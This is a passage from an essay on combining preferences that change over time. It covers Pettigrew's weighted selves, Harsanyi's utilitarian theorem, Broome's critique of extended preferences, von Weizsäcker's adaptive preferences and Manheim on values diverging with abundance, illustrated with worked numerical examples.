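B: 6w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 6w

Going abroad wins if w, the weight on her preferences today, is more than 5/9. With equal weights, staying near home wins by 9 to 8.5. With two thirds of the weight on today, going abroad wins by 9 to 8. Her preferences at the two dates don't determine w.

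The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends averages of this kind. He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, since he knew becoming a parent might change his values. Pettigrew suggests that people in this position treat themselves as collectives of past, present and future selves with different values. He rejects attempts to avoid the problem by denying that a person's utilities change, appealing to higher-order utilities, or supposing that one utility function is the true one.

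In Pettigrew's method, a person takes a weighted sum of her selves' utilities for each possible outcome, then multiplies each sum by the probability she assigns to that outcome today. For example, Nora might think there is only an even chance that staying would change her, and that otherwise she would keep rating B at 6. Her expected later rating of B would then be 9 instead of 12, and A would win if the weight on her present utilities was more than a third.

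Two of Pettigrew's cases show why neither present nor future preferences should get all the weight. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. There is no risk if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably come to prefer the very child she has, as many parents do, but few people would think that this later preference makes it right not to wait. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but would probably hate it at ninety, so his present enthusiasm is a poor reason to pay.

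Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the method gives little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to one. Pettigrew does suggest that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to those of the present self, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices the present self justly benefits from. By this standard, Fernando can reasonably commit part of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same reasoning would favour the portraits, though one could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's method allows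 this only because it allows almost any weights. Burri doubts that any other decision theory could do much better.

It is also unclear whether Nora's 7 and 12 are on the same scale. If we halved every rating she would give after staying near home, the new numbers would describe the same later preferences, but B would then get 6 at both dates and A would win whatever the weights. The zero-one rule, one of several that Pettigrew considers, makes the scales match by giving each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. But it also assumes that every self cares equally about the difference between its best and worst options, even if one of them hardly minds which it gets. Burri explains that Pettigrew treats utilities as measuring how much a person values things rather than as shorthand for her choices. This makes comparisons between selves meaningful, but they still require evidence beyond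 what each self would choose.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarians judge outcomes by the total welfare of everyone affected. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave an argument for it. His theorem has three conditions:

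1. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Society's ranking of prospects has the same form.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

It follows that society's utility, W, is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a possible constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

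Suppose, for example, that Nora and her brother each get a utility of 1 from a holiday and 0 without one. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which of them goes, and in another it decides whether both go or neither does. Both lotteries give each sibling an even chance of a holiday, so each sibling is indifferent between them, and society must be indifferent too. Society also values each lottery at the average value of its outcomes. If we set the value of neither going at zero, the value of both going must therefore equal the value of Nora going alone plus the value of her brother going alone.

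This rules out giving extra value to outcomes in which the two fare equally well. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the second lottery, in which neither has to watch the other leave, and would therefore reject the third condition.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. If we doubled all of Nora's utilities and halved her weight, the combined ranking would stay the same, so the weights mean little until we can compare her utility with her brother's. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) extends the argument from different people to different times in one life. We could try to apply it to Nora's present and later selves, but each self would have to rank every prospect, including lives she never leads. Even then, we wouldn't know whether her present self's weight should be above 5/9.

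### A preference that everyone might share

Harsanyi thought that people could compare their welfare by imagining themselves in one another's place. Someone might compare being a nurse to being a banker, taking on the character and tastes of each. Philosophers and economists call preferences between such lives extended preferences. Harsanyi argued, briefly in 1955 and at length in a 1977 book, that everyone's extended preferences are the same. He reasoned that any difference between two people's preferences must have a cause, such as their upbringing, and that if the description of each life includes all these causes, nothing remains that could make people rank the lives differently.

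This is close to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are alike, because in both cases a difference between people becomes a difference between the things they compare. Also in 1977, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed counting as goods "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate", and concluded that everyone should then have the same utility function. Stigler and Becker would have called that ability consumption capital.

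Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi confused what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In Broome's example, a person cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and cares more about comfort as she gets older. At age t, her utility is

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. U rises from 3.81 at age 30 to 3.93 at age 60, but this doesn't mean she likes getting older. Multiplying U by 100/t gives a function that ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement exactly as U does at each age, but it falls from 12.70 to 6.55 over the same years. Both functions show how her preferences between comfort and excitement change with age, but neither shows how she feels about her age.

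Harsanyi's argument has the same flaw. A function that included every cause of preference could apply to everyone, but it would contain a different ranking for each set of causes. Broome says he would rather live as an academic, with an academic's character, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer her own life. Full descriptions of both lives don't make the two people agree, because each still compares the lives by their own values.

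Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi and Arrow. If he had the adviser's entire character, nothing of his own would remain, so her life would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same is true of anyone who imagines living her life, so rational and well-informed people should agree on how good it is. Broome accepts everything except this conclusion. A stranger's preference can't make the adviser's life better than an academic's, so preferences would have to match an independent fact about which life is better, and Broome doubts that there always is one. He and the adviser could both be well informed and still disagree about how much knowledge is worth compared with luxury, as critics of convergence would expect.

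### What shared tastes would settle

Broome's objection shows that we can't prove people share tastes by listing everything that causes their preferences, but it doesn't refute the claim that they do. If two people rank music appreciation and prestige in the same way, as Stigler and Becker suppose, they share a preference about things they want.

But shared tastes aren't enough to make people's welfare comparable. When a music lover's capital doubled from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, her gain from listening rose from 80 to 160. If we subtracted 100 from her utility for each unit of capital, she would still listen for the same hours at each level of skill, but her total utility would fall from −20 to −40 as her capital doubled. So we can't tell from her listening whether skill makes her better off. We would need to know what she thinks of the skill itself, for example whether she would pay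 for lessons.

Two people could also rank everything the same way while one of them benefits twice as much from everything. To compare their well-being, we have to assume that the same goods, used with the same skill, make both equally well off. This assumption may often be reasonable, but we can't learn from their choices whether it is true.

Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that if preferences were our only source of information about well-being, we couldn't compare one person's well-being with another's. He takes this as a reason to reject the view that they are our only source. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think that extended preferences make more sense than critics allow, but doubt that such preferences can provide the comparisons.

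Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* offers a new version of the extended preferences approach and mentions an alternative called equivalent income. Suppose a sick woman with an income of 40,000 would give up 15,000 to be healthy. Her equivalent income is 25,000, which we can compare with other people's without asking who feels more. But if she got used to her illness and would give up only 5,000, her equivalent income would rise to 35,000, though her health and income had not changed.

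This makes it hard to meet a requirement that Voorhoeve sets for a public standard of welfare in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. He thinks each person should, as far as is reasonable, be able to recognise in the standard the things she wants, weighted by how much they matter to her. The sick woman could recognise her wants in both figures, but at different times.

### When a policy changes tastes

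To avoid comparing different people's welfare, economists often look for Pareto improvements, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But if a policy changes tastes, "better off" has several meanings. Suppose a town closes its centre to cars. Beforehand, every resident rates streets with cars at 8 and car-free streets at 5. A year later, every resident rates car-free streets at 7 and streets with cars at 4.

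| Possible meaning of "everyone is better off" | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the change beforehand | No, they rated it 5 against 8 |
| Everyone prefers the change now | Yes, they rate it 7 against 4 |
| Everyone is more satisfied than before | No, satisfaction fell from 8 to 7, if the two scales match |

The mayor could truthfully say that all the residents now support her policy, and they could truthfully reply that they were happier before it.

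Approval in hindsight is also a doubtful test of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

When a person's preferences change, a rise in her utility at one time with no fall at any other doesn't show that she is better off. The economist Menahem Yaari assumed otherwise in a model of addiction, and Broome shows why the assumption fails. Suppose a woman's preferences between whisky, w, and bread, b, depend on how much whisky she drank yesterday, v. We could write her utility as vw + b. If she has three units of whisky and four of bread today, her utility is 7 if she drank one unit yesterday and 10 if she drank two. But w + b/v describes the same preferences between whisky and bread, and it falls from 7 to 5. Whether the extra drink seems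 to have done her good therefore depends on which formula the economist chose.

### Improvements that don't go in circles

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table being measured. He thinks we could still use the rod if we knew how its length changed.

His theory mainly concerns one person whose preferences depend on her own past consumption. He calls her preferences adaptive if, whenever she prefers Y to X while used to X, she also prefers Y once she is used to Y. For example, if she lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she moves there and gets used to it. The definition also allows her to prefer whichever city she is used to.

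Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, then considers improvement sequences, in which a person in each situation, with the preferences she has formed there, prefers the next one. Such a sequence would be a poor guide to welfare if it could end where it began. He notes that this could happen to someone who values change for its own sake. For example, she might prefer the country whenever she lives in town and the town whenever she lives in the country.

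Adaptive preferences don't rule out circles by themselves. Von Weizsäcker gives an example like this one:

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| X | Y, X, Z |
| Y | Z, Y, X |
| Z | X, Z, Y |

These preferences are adaptive, but a person who has them can move from X to Y, then to Z, and back to X, preferring each move when she makes it.

He proves that circles can't occur if preferences are also continuous and meet certain technical conditions, and people always prefer more of every good. Conversely, suppose there are no circles, and a person's long-run choices on a given budget don't depend on her initial tastes. He proves that there is then a fixed function, V, that is higher for Y than for X exactly when an improvement sequence leads from X to Y. V therefore ranks all her situations consistently, though her preferences keep changing.

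The reason is easy to see in a special case. Suppose we could measure satisfaction on one scale as tastes change, and every situation were most satisfying to someone used to it. Each improvement would then raise a person's satisfaction, and getting used to her new situation would never lower it. She might start at 10, move up to 12, rise to 13 as she adapts, and then move up to 15. She couldn't be back where she started, because her satisfaction there was only 10. The general proof needs only her rankings, so it avoids Broome's objection.

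But a higher V doesn't always mean a person is better off. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg points out that drinking and smoking also create a taste for more. Someone could become an alcoholic through steps that she prefers at the time. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying where they are, but someone who foresees alcoholism may refuse the first drink. Vanberg also worries that a government could use V to force people straight to the end of a sequence, as parents make a child play the piano.

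A society may also be unable to reach a higher V. Von Weizsäcker suggests that the British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own system of paying for health care, and that one of the three may still rank highest. Voters in the other two countries would probably reject it.

If preferences are adaptive, people who want a change beforehand will still want it afterwards. But people who approve of a change afterwards may not have wanted it beforehand, as the town without cars shows, so approval is harder to win beforehand than afterwards. Von Weizsäcker nevertheless trusts later approval more than this would suggest. He praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected, and treats later sales as evidence of improvement. The sales show that customers now want the product, but not that they are more satisfied than they were without it.

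### Whether abundance drives values apart

David Manheim, who writes about AI safety, expects people's values to become less alike as they grow richer, which would make their preferences harder to combine. He argues that early humans had a few simple desires, for food, sex and success in fights. People agree that they want more food when it is scarce. Once they have plenty, they keep looking for something better, but what they look for depends more and more on chance, so one person wants a particular sourdough and another a particular cheese.

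Manheim thinks something similar happens to moral values. People who no longer have to struggle to protect their families begin to disagree about how much to care about animals, the elderly or criminals. He concludes that people will find more to disagree about as they need fewer things.

But different tastes often make it easier to satisfy everyone. If Nora wants the olives and her brother wants the cheese, they can both be happy with one plate. They are more likely to quarrel if they want the same thing and only one can have it. People compete for status in this way, and their shared desire for it may explain much of the variety that Manheim attributes to chance. One person competes at tennis and another at publishing research, but both may want to be admired. Manheim replies that chance still determines which achievements people admire.

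His argument is stronger for moral disagreements, because people who disagree about animals may have to live under the same law on slaughterhouses. He offers a plausible history but no measurements. Hunter-gatherers also want happiness and meaning, so human values may never have been as simple as he suggests.

In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that people with different moral preferences look for deals that give each side more of what it wants. For example, an animal lover might pay a farmer to keep his hens outdoors. Manheim objects that this approach requires stable values, but getting what we want may change what we want next. One answer is to treat values that change predictably as fixed values that depend on circumstances, much as Becker did with his extended utility function. Manheim doubts that values change predictably enough for this to work.

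### Methods that don't need a fixed target

Several ways of combining preferences remain usable even if nobody has one true ranking that lasts a lifetime.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require every version of every person to agree | Only their rankings | It often gives no answer |
| Follow improvement sequences | Adaptive preferences and von Weizsäcker's other conditions | It can approve of harmful habits, and it ranks situations for only one person |
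| Add weighted utilities | A common scale and a choice of weights | Either can reverse the result |
| Compare equivalent incomes | A reference situation, such as good health | The results change as people's tastes do |
| Vote or bargain | Rules about who takes part | Future selves can't take part |

Requiring agreement is the safest method, and the ParetoUD objective for AI systems uses a version of it. But it can leave people with no acceptable choice. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh would regret writing a novel, because writing it would raise her standards so that the novel no longer met them. She would also regret not writing it, because it would have met her present standards.

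Weighted sums always give an answer, but Harsanyi's idea of a preference that everyone shares can't supply the scale or the weights. People have to choose these and give their reasons. The choice matters less if every reasonable set of weights gives the same result. If Nora expected to rate the job near home at 8 later, instead of 12, she should go abroad unless today's preferences had less than a fifth of the weight. With the original rating of 12, she should go abroad only if today's preferences have more than 5/9 of the weight. That is close enough to equal weights that reasonable people could disagree about which job she should take.

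Vanberg points out that a view like Sugden's, which puts people's freedom to choose first, needs no single correct ranking. Nora could take the job she prefers today. She could also ask for a one-year contract abroad and decide again when it ends, though the year away will have influenced what she wants.
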